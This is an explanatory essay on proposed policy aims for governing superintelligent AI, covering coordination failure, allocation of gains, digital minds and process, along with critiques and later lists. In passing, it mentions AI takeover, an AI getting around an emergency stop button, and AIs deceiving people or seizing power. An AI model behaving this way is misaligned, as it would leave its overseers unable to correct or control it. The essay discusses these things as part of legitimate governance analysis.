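# Policy aims for governing superintelligent AI and the problem of global coordination failure

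## What does it mean to set policy aims for superintelligent AI?

Superintelligence is general artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability. Nobody has built it, but many of the largest AI companies are trying to build human-level machines, and some researchers think that machines could go far beyond that level this century. States, companies and the public would then have to decide how fast to develop the technology, who should control it and who should gain from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an early list of aims for those decisions in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They set out twelve policy desiderata, qualities that a good policy should have and that people can use to judge proposals. One of the twelve concerns the failure of rivals to cooperate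 over a technology that could destroy them all.

### The vocabulary

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced this definition in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when the foundation was about to make AI risk a funding priority. The definition is based on the AI's effects, so it can apply to any kind of system. On Karnofsky's more detailed test, AI would qualify if it could do the work behind more than half of the world's wages at roughly the cost of human workers. A system good only at surveillance might also qualify if it changed societies enough.

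AI counts as transformative only if it brings change comparable to the industrial revolution, which is a very high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, observed that most readers confuse this with the "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the bar is also vague, because it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters often substitute something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

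*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Definitions vary so much that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes the term as overloaded and cites writers who think AGI has already arrived. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as the standard. They split human cognition into ten abilities, following a model from the psychology of intelligence, weight them equally, and test AI systems on them much as psychologists test people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero on the ability to store new long-term memories. These scores don't describe today's models, but they show that an AI system can be far ahead of people at some tasks and completely lack a basic human ability.

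Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but writers differ on how much more. Bostrom and his co-authors require general intelligence that greatly exceeds human capacities and could bring about revolutionary advances across many sectors much faster than today's civilisation can. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) that Dafoe also co-wrote, sets a higher threshold, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist but not a whole research institute might therefore meet only the first definition.

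Bostrom and colleagues use *governance* to include norms and arrangements that come from AI companies, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as governments, so a company's plan for its own research counts as a policy proposal just as a bill does. Governance differs from AI safety, which Dafoe (2018) describes in *AI Governance* as the technical question of how to build the machine. Governance is about the institutions around the people who build and use the machine, including whether those people have the time and incentives to be careful.

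An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could occur even if everyone survived, for example under a tyranny that could never be overthrown.

### The question, and what it takes for granted

Bostrom and colleagues ask what general properties proposals for managing a transition to superintelligence should have. They suppose, rather than argue, that the transition may come this century, that cheap machines could then replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and that early versions might quickly build better ones, a process known as an intelligence explosion. They also suppose that economic growth could speed up by several orders of magnitude and that the risks would be substantial, including existential ones.

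A footnote in the paper mentions surveys, published in the 2010s, in which most of the machine learning researchers surveyed expected human-level machine intelligence by 2050 or 2060. The paper's argument doesn't depend on these forecasts. It is conditional on a set of assumptions, and the paper invites readers who think one of them is false to treat the whole thing as an intellectual exercise.

This caution grew over time. In the abstract of the first version, a 2016 working paper titled *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the coming decades or century. In the 2018 version, they called it a speculative prospect and declined to argue for it. They also changed the title and added the idea of a "vector field". A reader who compared the two texts in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for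 Superintelligent AI* found that the group of desiderata about how decisions get made had grown from one, "Responsibility and wisdom", to three. The 2018 text became a chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by S. Matthew Liao (Oxford University Press, 2020).

In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Liao's book, Symons (2025) judged that parts of the chapter arguably depend on unrealistic predictions about how soon superintelligent machines will come. He still thought the chapter useful as a kind of philosophical fable. Early modern philosophers reasoned about the state by imagining people without one, and Symons suggested that imagining a superintelligent future can similarly sharpen questions about wealth, risk and the pace of change that we face anyway.

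The fable is closer to reality now than when he wrote. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in a version where an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check. AI also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, each of which could let a user of a machine gain unauthorized powers over it. All of these results come from OpenAI's own accounts, took a great deal of money and computing power, and fall short of superintelligence. An intelligence explosion depends on AI doing AI research, and Genewein and colleagues say that this automation "has only just begun" and that nobody knows when it will run into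 obstacles. Predictions therefore differ widely. Some researchers expect AGI within a decade or less and explosive change soon after, while others expect a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

Much of that disagreement is about how computing power turns into ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and that better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computation. Multiply these and you get

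1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11,

which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten years of that would be a factor of ten billion. If ability grew in proportion to effective compute, it would explode. If each further step in ability took several times as much compute as the last, the same ten billion would buy only steady progress, and nobody can say for certain which of these (or what mixture) is right. But suppose the pessimists are right and the best systems stop improving tomorrow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so that work costing a billion dollars in computation today would cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years. Even then, policy would have to deal with very cheap access to what only a few can now afford.

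### The vector field approach

People disagree about what policy is for, so a list of aims that only utilitarians or only conservatives could accept would win little support. Bostrom and colleagues ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should move a policy, whatever position one starts from. They do not argue for the correct moral theory or work out what each theory implies in turn.

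Their example is economic equality. Some ideologies make it a central aim of the state, while others require the state to do little or nothing beyond relieving extreme poverty. Let *X* be the weight a person thinks states should give to equality today, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. We can then look for a claim of this form: whatever a person's *X*, they should replace it with *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) under *Y*, where *f*<sub>Y</sub> is a fairly simple function that applies to all positions.

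The simplest case is addition. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, one person gives equality a weight of 2 and another gives it 7, and that the new circumstances justify adding 1. They move to 3 and 8. They still disagree by the same amount, but both can support a change in the same direction. The name comes from the vector field in mathematics, which attaches an arrow to every point of a space. Here each point is a political or moral position, and its arrow shows which way to move. The function need not be a sum. People might instead need to think of equality differently, because some kinds of inequality would cease to matter and others would matter more.

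The choice of function matters for someone who gives equality no weight at all. If *f* adds a fixed amount, that person has to start caring about equality, but if *f* multiplies the weight by one and a half, the weight stays at zero. Bostrom and colleagues don't estimate *f*, and they offer the field as a metaphor. So the method gives a direction to move in but not a distance, and it provides no rate of exchange for when two aims that both deserve more weight, such as speed and safety, conflict.

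It can also fail outright, as they acknowledge. Suppose the prospect of superintelligence had an unrelated implication for each ideology, so that libertarians should care more about equality, socialists less, and greens about something else altogether. Then *f* would be a lookup table, with one entry per ideology and no general rule connecting them. Policy analysts would again have to defend one theory or work through each separately.

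The reader who compared the two versions took the approach to mean that facts matter separately from values. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* replied that the approach needs something stronger, a shared way in which facts matter. If one person thinks mostly about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may affect their views in largely unrelated ways. This seems right, so the method works better for some aims than for others. Almost every ideology needs people to exist, so a higher risk of extinction pushes almost all of them in the same direction. A common direction is much less certain for equality.

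Bostrom and colleagues admit only desiderata that are *universalizable*, meaning that the recommended change must still be desirable when it becomes a general rule. Suppose superintelligence gave countries A and B each a stronger reason than usual to harm the other. This pattern is perfectly regular, and one could derive from it the recommendation "put greater emphasis on attacking each other". They exclude such a recommendation because nobody would want everyone to follow it.

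### When each party's best choice is bad for all

The condition rules out mutual attack as an aim, but A and B still have the same reasons to attack. When parties act on such reasons, the result is a *coordination failure*, an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. Four ideas from economics and game theory help explain how this happens.

An *externality* is an effect of someone's action on people who had no part in it, as when a neighbour's bonfire fills your house with smoke. Dafoe regards the extreme risks of advanced AI as negative externalities that are unusually hard to manage, because the harm may be enormous and difficult to predict, and will cross borders and generations. A developer who bears only a small part of a worldwide risk has too little reason to reduce it.

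A *public good* benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. A street lamp is a public good because it lights the way for everyone who passes. Each resident is tempted to let the others pay for it, so the street may stay dark even though all of them would gladly have paid their share. Protection against a worldwide catastrophe is also a public good, and people may fail to provide it for the same reason.

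In both games, two players each choose whether to cooperate. The table ranks the outcomes for one player, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst); the other player's ranking is the mirror image.

| | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only I cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A player who doesn't cooperate gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. Both therefore end up with 2 when they could have had 3. For example, two rival shops may both open on Sundays for fear of losing customers to each other, although both owners would rather have the day off and would sell as much during the week if both closed.

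In an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other does. The second name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each would gladly hunt the stag with the other, but neither wants to go after it alone and catch nothing.

The two rows differ only in that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places, but the games need different remedies. In the assurance game, good evidence that the other side will cooperate can be enough, because then neither side has a reason to back out. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence makes cheating at least as tempting as before, so something has to change the payoffs themselves, such as a penalty that both sides expect to suffer if they cheat. What an agreement between rival AI developers would have to contain therefore depends heavily on which game they are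 playing.

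## What should any policy for superintelligent AI achieve?

Bostrom and colleagues proposed twelve policy aims, one of which is to avert a catastrophic coordination failure. They derived each aim from a special circumstance that a transition to superintelligence would create or make much more extreme than usual. They sorted the aims under four headings: efficiency (how much total benefit there is), allocation (who gets how much of it), population (the creation and treatment of new beings, especially digital ones), and process (how people make the decisions).

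| Heading | Special circumstance | Desideratum | A policy meets it if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Growth could be vast and fast | Expeditious progress | safe superintelligence very probably arrives in the end, and useful products reach people soon |
| | AI could destroy humanity | AI safety | developers can make AI behave as intended at a bearable cost, and have reason to do so |
| | Rivals may fail catastrophically to coordinate | Conditional stabilisation | somebody takes drastic measures in time if nothing less would avert catastrophe |
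| | Change may outrun institutions | Non-turbulence | political systems keep order and adapt |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | Universal benefit | everyone alive at the transition gets some of the gains |
| | Great wealth makes generosity cheap | Epsilon-magnanimity | a tiny share of resources goes to the many values it could satisfy |
| | Wealth and power may shift, and nobody knows to whom | Continuity | institutions stay stable enough for people to make deals, and the shifts are no larger than necessary |
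| Population | Digital minds may have interests | Mind crime prevention | people avoid or minimise the mistreatment of sentient digital minds |
| | Digital minds can multiply quickly | Population policy | people coordinate their decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | The problems are new, deep and technical | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | whoever governs the transition combines these to an uncommon degree |
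| | Events may move very fast | Speed and decisiveness | authorities can act quickly across the world, or can slow the technology down |
| | Old norms may stop working | Adaptability | rules and norms can change to fit |

### Efficiency

An outcome is inefficient if some alternative would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Almost everyone already wants to avoid inefficiency, so Bostrom and colleagues looked for kinds of waste that superintelligence would make unusually serious. One is never developing superintelligence. It could open up resources far beyond Earth, through self-replicating spacecraft, and make lives much longer and healthier. Bostrom and colleagues want humanity to reach this potential eventually, and soon enough for people alive today to benefit. An old person who hopes for a cure for ageing will care much more about the timing than someone who thinks only about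 the far future.

On AI safety, they would judge a plan by how much good safety work it leads to. They also want safety techniques to be cheap. A control method that doubles the cost of running an AI helps little if a developer in a hurry leaves it out.

*Stabilisation* means changing how people govern the world so that a dangerous technology doesn't lead to catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons it might become necessary. Superintelligence might help somebody invent a cheap, easily built device that can destroy humanity. Developers might enter a *race dynamic*, in which they give up safety to be first. Countries that protect digital workers from exploitation might also lose business to countries that don't, until hardly any country protects these workers.

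The aim is that if global coordination failure would cause a catastrophe without drastic measures, somebody takes those measures in time. A person who expects ordinary diplomacy to be enough can accept this aim without supporting anything drastic. But nobody will know in advance whether drastic measures will be needed, so the option to take them has to exist beforehand. Such measures might include setting up a *singleton* (a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level), beginning intensive global surveillance, or suppressing dangerous knowledge. The ability to do any of these could be dangerous even if nobody ever needed it. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend milder preparations, such as more research on global governance and more effort on today's international problems, partly as practice for harder ones.

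Non-turbulence is the least dramatic efficiency aim. Parliaments may rush through bad rules, or take so long to pass good ones that they are out of date. The problem is probably worse internationally, where institutions are weaker and countries usually need years or decades to work out a new norm or treaty.

### Allocation

If somebody built superintelligence, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of an accident that killed everyone. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that anyone who gives weight to fairness should want her to share the gains if things go well. They generalise this into a *Risk Compensation Principle*: when one person's activity puts others at risk, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself, whether or not the harm happens.

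Policy for superintelligent AI can't rely on compensation after the harm, because human extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. If a factory poisons a field, a court can make the owner pay the farmer, and the prospect of paying gives the owner a reason to be careful. This stops working when the victim is dead or the culprit is bankrupt. Any compensation for the risk of extinction has to come from the futures in which extinction doesn't occur.

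Bostrom and colleagues point out a problem with this principle in a footnote. Suppose a laboratory is working on a vaccine that would benefit the whole world but puts its neighbours at a small risk. If the laboratory has to pay for the risk and can't collect anything for the wider benefit, it may give up work that everyone should want. Charging for harms alone can therefore be worse than not charging at all. Compensating people also isn't the same as getting their consent. Under universal benefit, the girl in Azerbaijan would share in the gains but have no say in whether to take the risk.

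How large could her share be? Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so rich that 5% of its output would pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. With the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the sum is

7.6 billion × $40,000 ≈ $304 trillion a year,

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6 quadrillion.

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for what money buys in each country. The economy would therefore have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, so six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

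So whether anyone now alive would receive the money depends almost entirely on which growth rate is right. The example also includes futuristic healthcare and entertainment, but the income alone uses up the whole 5%. Ben Pace, in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, suggested that 0.00001% of GDP might be enough to give everyone the same income. That would require an economy half a million times larger than the one in the 5% example.

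*Epsilon-magnanimity* is a guaranteed minimum of generosity, named after *epsilon*, the mathematician's symbol for a very small positive quantity. If a poor state gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid rather than nothing, the world's poor gain little. But if a state were so rich that 0.1% of its income would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, giving that much rather than nothing would make an enormous difference, and going from 0.1% to 10% might add little.

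This is why the minimum deserves more attention than the average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether such a state gives 10% or nothing. On average it gives 5%, fifty times as much as a state that reliably gives 0.1%. But it has only a 50% chance of ending poverty, while the reliable state is certain to end it.

Bostrom and colleagues make the same point with a planner who cares mostly about consumers who like meat and only a little about animals. In a poor economy, this planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the economy grows, protecting the animals eventually costs so little that even slight concern is enough to end the practice, whereas a planner with no concern for them would never end it.

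They give three reasons for such a minimum. Many people alive today would prefer a future with it, because they hold values that lose out only because resources are scarce. It is also a precaution that requires few resources for anyone unsure which moral views are right. Some people simply want to be generous, or at least "to not be a complete jerk".

The aim doesn't settle every dispute about values, though, because it covers only values that limited resources can satisfy and that nobody opposes for reasons other than the resources required. If one group wants a religious practice to spread and another wants it to disappear, no amount of resources will satisfy both. A small share of resources also won't satisfy somebody who wants as many happy beings as possible, since there could always be more.

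Continuity is meant to limit two kinds of upheaval. *Concentration* means that wealth or power ends up in fewer hands, and *permutation* means that people's future positions have little to do with their present ones. Superintelligence could cause concentration by replacing labour, because capital is distributed much less equally than wages. The first developer might also gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Automated police and surveillance could let rulers govern without the support of the public or the elite.

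Even if everyone plays fair, a small lead can become a huge one. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), give a toy model in which growth itself keeps accelerating. Let a country's economy at time *t* be e<sup>t²</sup>, and let a rival be one unit of time ahead on the same path, at e<sup>(t+1)²</sup>. The rival's economy is then larger by a factor of

e<sup>(t+1)² − t²</sup> = e<sup>2t+1</sup>,

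which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the factor would stay the same forever. The rival hasn't cheated or found a better policy; it just started earlier.

Nobody knows yet who will have that lead, which Bostrom and colleagues see as a reason to make deals now. They borrow the idea of a *veil of ignorance* from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Most people would rather have certain power over one life (their own) than a 10% chance of power over ten lives, although the average number of lives is the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this reasoning to the United States and China, arguing that each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

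If the value of a share is its square root, each further slice is worth less than the last. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A deal is possible even if both sides are overconfident. If one thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the other 50%, they need shares of at least 0.7² = 49% and 0.5² = 25%, which add up to less than the whole. But if each side values a share of power in proportion to its size, they will demand 70% and 50%, and no division can satisfy both. The argument therefore depends on whether governments value additional power less as they gain more of it. This is plausible for most individuals, but much less clear for states that see each other as threats.

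The deal would also have to bind the winner, who afterwards would be choosing between 0.45 and 1 and would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very hard to make, though they think AI could help. Bostrom and colleagues want continuity partly because an agreement made behind the veil is worth little if the institutions that would enforce it collapse during the transition.

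But not everyone has a reason to fear permutation. Suppose three people own 1, 1 and 10 units of wealth, and then draw lots for one another's positions. Each can expect 4 on average, so the poorer two stand to gain if the upheaval itself does no damage. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people who favour redistribution on moral grounds usually want to reduce inequality, not to have a few of the poor swap places with the rich. So continuity has weaker support than AI safety. It appeals mainly to people who have something to lose, or who think that sudden shifts of wealth and power are wrong in themselves.

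### Population

If digital minds come to exist, they could be unlike any beings governments have dealt with, because somebody could copy one in moments, run it much faster than a human brain, or keep it running indefinitely. *Mind crime* is computation that is wrong because of what happens inside it, whatever its effects on the outside world. An example is mistreating a digital mind that can suffer.

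Bostrom and colleagues think that people could easily commit mind crime without noticing. Lawmakers have no experience with the welfare of software, and protecting it may seem as silly to them as laws against animal cruelty once seemed to many people. A mind inside a processor has no face and may have no way to complain. Even a well-meaning owner might not know what would harm it. Because copies could be very cheap to make, one careless operator might cause a great deal of suffering in a short time. Some training methods already create large numbers of artificial agents that compete with one another, and it is unclear how sophisticated such agents can become before they have feelings that matter morally.

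Commercial incentives could make this harder to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build AI companions that act as if they had feelings, whether or not they do, because customers will want them. They also expect developers to train AIs to prefer servitude or to deny being sentient, because that is convenient for the owners. What an AI says about its own feelings would then be poor evidence either way. They compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which have been bred to grow about four times faster than in the 1950s and have no say in it.

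Population policy would matter even if nobody mistreated digital minds. In many rich countries, people may have as many children as they can, and the state helps when parents fail to provide for them. This arrangement would soon collapse if a parent could create a million children in an afternoon. Bostrom and colleagues favor requiring would-be creators to meet certain conditions first. A creator might, for example, have to set aside enough money to give the new mind a decent life. Without such conditions, society might end up with vast numbers of beings who have only what they need to keep working, and whose owners shut them down as soon as they stop being profitable.

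Copying would also undermine democracy. Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gives the vote to one digital person, and that person and each of its copies make a new copy every day. After 26 days there are 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, and they will probably all vote the same way. Bostrom and colleagues see three possible responses, all unattractive. The country could deny equal votes to some persons, even if their minds are just like human ones. It could restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote. Or it could let people buy political power by paying for copies, which wastes money and marginalizes those who can't afford it.

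One form of unequal voting would make votes hereditary. A person who has one vote and makes three copies would share it with them, leaving each with a quarter. Making copies would no longer increase a family's total vote, which would remove the political incentive to do it. But the rule would also apply to human children, so descendants of large families would each have a smaller share of a vote than descendants of small ones. Hanson has suggested weighting votes by how fast a mind runs, which would stop a candidate from winning with millions of slow, cheap copies but would also give more power to minds that can afford fast computers.

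The problem may be easier to avoid with rights other than voting. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. They warn that even these rights could make an AI takeover easier, and call for more research before anyone grants them.

### Process

The process aims concern whoever governs the transition, which could be one person, a government or a network of institutions. Bostrom and colleagues expect many ordinary assumptions to fail, so decision-makers will often have to reason from first principles. They will also need wisdom, meaning that they reliably get the most important things at least approximately right and are willing to abandon a mistaken plan. They need to understand the technology too. Expert advisers can help, but a leader who can't follow a technical argument has little basis for choosing between experts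 who disagree.

Rapid change would make all of this harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of history running ten times faster, with people still thinking at their normal speed. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within a day.

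Bostrom and colleagues want authorities to be able to change constitutions and impose global arrangements much faster than states usually negotiate treaties. They would also accept slowing the technology until slower institutions can keep up. The missile crisis suggests that slowing the technology is the better option where it is possible, because a government can speed up its procedures but can do little to shorten the time people need to think.

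Adaptability is about norms that people now take for granted. Many actions, such as surgery or the sale of a house, are acceptable only because the people affected consent to them. Bostrom and colleagues ask what would happen to this norm if somebody built a *super-persuader*, an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would no longer show that a deal was in a person's interest. They suggest that it might then count only if the person had their own AI adviser, much as the law gives extra protection to children.

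Some evidence suggests that AI can change firmly held beliefs. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, people briefly discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4. Afterwards they were about a fifth less confident that the theories were true, and the change lasted about two months. This is weak evidence that AI could become a super-persuader, because follow-up work suggests that the conversations worked mainly by presenting relevant facts. An AI that could convince people of any falsehood equally well would be far more worrying.

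Political participation might need similar re-examination. People defend it as a way to bring more information into decisions and make many interests count, and they also value it for its own sake. A superintelligent AI might gather the information and predict what everyone wants without asking them. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that some norms may have to go, others will need a new interpretation, and others will need stronger protection than they have today, though they don't conclude that elections should end.

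### Where the aims conflict

The sharpest conflict is probably between conditional stabilisation and continuity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage may be preferable, because that actor could step in if the world were about to destroy itself. They later list the same advantage among the ways a single actor could end up determining the entire future.

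The wording avoids an outright contradiction, since continuity forbids only concentration that is "unnecessarily large". But it doesn't specify how much concentration is necessary. Suppose a world without a stabilising power has a 10% chance of extinction, and creating one removes this risk but brings a 20% chance of permanent tyranny. Creating it is worthwhile only if the tyranny would be less than half as bad as extinction. People disagree widely about that comparison and about both probabilities, so a common policy direction is hard to find here.

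The same conflict comes up in practical proposals. Some people want to merge all work on AGI into a single project, to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this could make it easier for a small group of humans to seize power. They think surveillance could help catch a terrorist with a biological weapon, or a group plotting a coup, but could also help an authoritarian government find its critics.

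Stabilisation may also conflict with adaptability. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its officials and soldiers with fresh copies, so their loyalty never wavered. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a world government's constitution might last for an extremely long time under such conditions, because no rival state would remain to challenge it. If its founders had made a moral mistake, it might be impossible to correct.

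Decisiveness also competes with consent and participation. Treaties and constitutional amendments are slow partly because many people have a chance to object. Authorities who can bypass these delays in an emergency can also bypass the objections. Although Bostrom and colleagues discuss legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability, the twelve desiderata protect them only indirectly, through adaptability, which lets people change norms "as appropriate". A government that cancelled elections because its AI could predict the results might claim that this change was appropriate, and the desiderata don't specify who should judge that claim.

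The conflict could also arise within an AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how sure should the AI be before it refuses? Obeying at once makes government more decisive, while refusing when in doubt protects everyone else but means the AI makes a political decision nobody elected it to make.

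AI safety and mind crime prevention can also conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that concern for an AI's welfare could rule out some methods of alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) and control. They also suggest that sentient digital minds should be able to refuse tasks for good reasons, which a developer who wants an AI to behave as intended in every case will find hard to accept. Giving an AI some rights might still help safety, because an AI that could pursue its goals openly might have less reason to deceive people or seize power.

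### Criticism and later lists

Pace praised the recommendations as reasonable and simple. His doubts in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* were more about the list's purpose. Bostrom and his co-authors repeatedly say that the list is not complete, but Pace couldn't tell what share of the important aims they thought they had found, or why they considered it useful to list them so early. His best guess was that Bostrom was starting a policy group led by Dafoe and wrote down what his earlier book implied for policy as an obvious starting point.

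Pace also observed that the aims under allocation and process would fit any technological revolution. This seems right for continuity, since steam power also made some people rich and ruined others. It is less convincing for universal benefit, because steam power didn't put people around the world at risk of extinction. Aims that fit earlier revolutions are no less important for AI. Pace found their generality encouraging. He had probably believed that sensible AI policy required a detailed understanding of the technology, and he now thought that people could make some progress without one.

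He was less comfortable with conditional stabilisation. Global surveillance seemed "terrible on the face of it" to him, and he suspected that moving straight to it was premature and that there were more fine-grained ways to think about it.

A commenter on the notes doubted that law could achieve much. The commenter argued that developers who expect either an immortal utopia or extinction within five years won't worry much about prison. Inspectors won't know what to look for, because each team invents its safety methods as it works, and even a reckless team will write long papers about safety. The commenter gave the example of rules that require an emergency stop button because nobody who wrote them considered that an AI might get around it.

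The point about inspectors is the stronger of the two. A company has investors, offices and expensive equipment, so a government can put pressure on it even if its founders are willing to go to prison. But if officials can't tell a safe project from a dangerous one, they won't know when to apply that pressure. AI safety and conditional stabilisation therefore both depend on somebody having technical understanding.

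MacAskill and Moorhouse organise their list around problems. They call a development a *grand challenge* if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperative. Their headings are AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, value lock-in, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, competitive pressures, epistemic disruption (damage to people's ability to reason together), abundance, and unknown unknowns.

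Much of this overlaps with the earlier list, but the emphasis differs. Bostrom and his co-authors treated the resources of space mainly as an opportunity not to be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the first country or company to reach them could come to dominate the rest without using force or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. They want early agreements on who may claim these resources, and a rule that missions beyond the solar system need broad international consent. They also extend the concern about wisdom from decision-makers to the public, who may believe clever falsehoods or, having learned to distrust persuasion, reject true arguments. They have no counterpart to the Risk Compensation Principle. They favour sharing the gains mostly to prevent conflict and concentration of power, and they don't argue that people are owed something for the danger.

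MacAskill and Moorhouse's most useful addition is a test for which aims need attention now. A problem needs attention now if it arises before superintelligence exists or if the opportunity to address it ends early. For example, a deal behind the veil of ignorance is impossible once everybody knows who has won. AI researchers can refuse to work for a reckless company today, but will lose most of that influence when machines can do their jobs. For some other problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse share the common expectation that a well-behaved superintelligence will solve them by itself.

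Other recent lists put more weight on whether anybody would adopt a proposal. Bostrom and colleagues intended to take political feasibility into account, but none of their twelve desiderata is about it, and they left concrete proposals to later work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists its desiderata in rough order of importance, starting with political feasibility. The second is at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, which would give the developer time to slow down and make the model easier to secure. The third is that no single country should control superintelligence. According to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum version of the same proposal, most of the gains come from having such a monopoly while preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The conflict between stabilisation and continuity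 recurs here as two requirements that one institution must meet.

Bostrom himself has moved in a similar direction. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules while people and states around the world buy shares in them. He compares this with other models on inclusiveness, practicality and whether the parties would have an incentive to take part. He calls his proposal very imperfect, but thinks it has advantages on these criteria, especially if AGI comes soon. Wide ownership would serve universal benefit to some extent, but the girl in Azerbaijan would get her share only if she, or somebody on her behalf, could afford to invest.

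## How should speed be weighed against safety?

Two of the aims that Bostrom and colleagues set out, expeditious progress and AI safety, conflict. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, many of the people who die during a delay would have lived had it come sooner. But launching it a year too early might kill everyone and prevent all future lives. How much delay a person should accept depends heavily on whether they count only people alive now or also those who might live later.

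### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted possible future people as well as those alive now, and began with what looks like an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each person lived for about a century, or three billion seconds, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

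But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that policy could cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. By that estimate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

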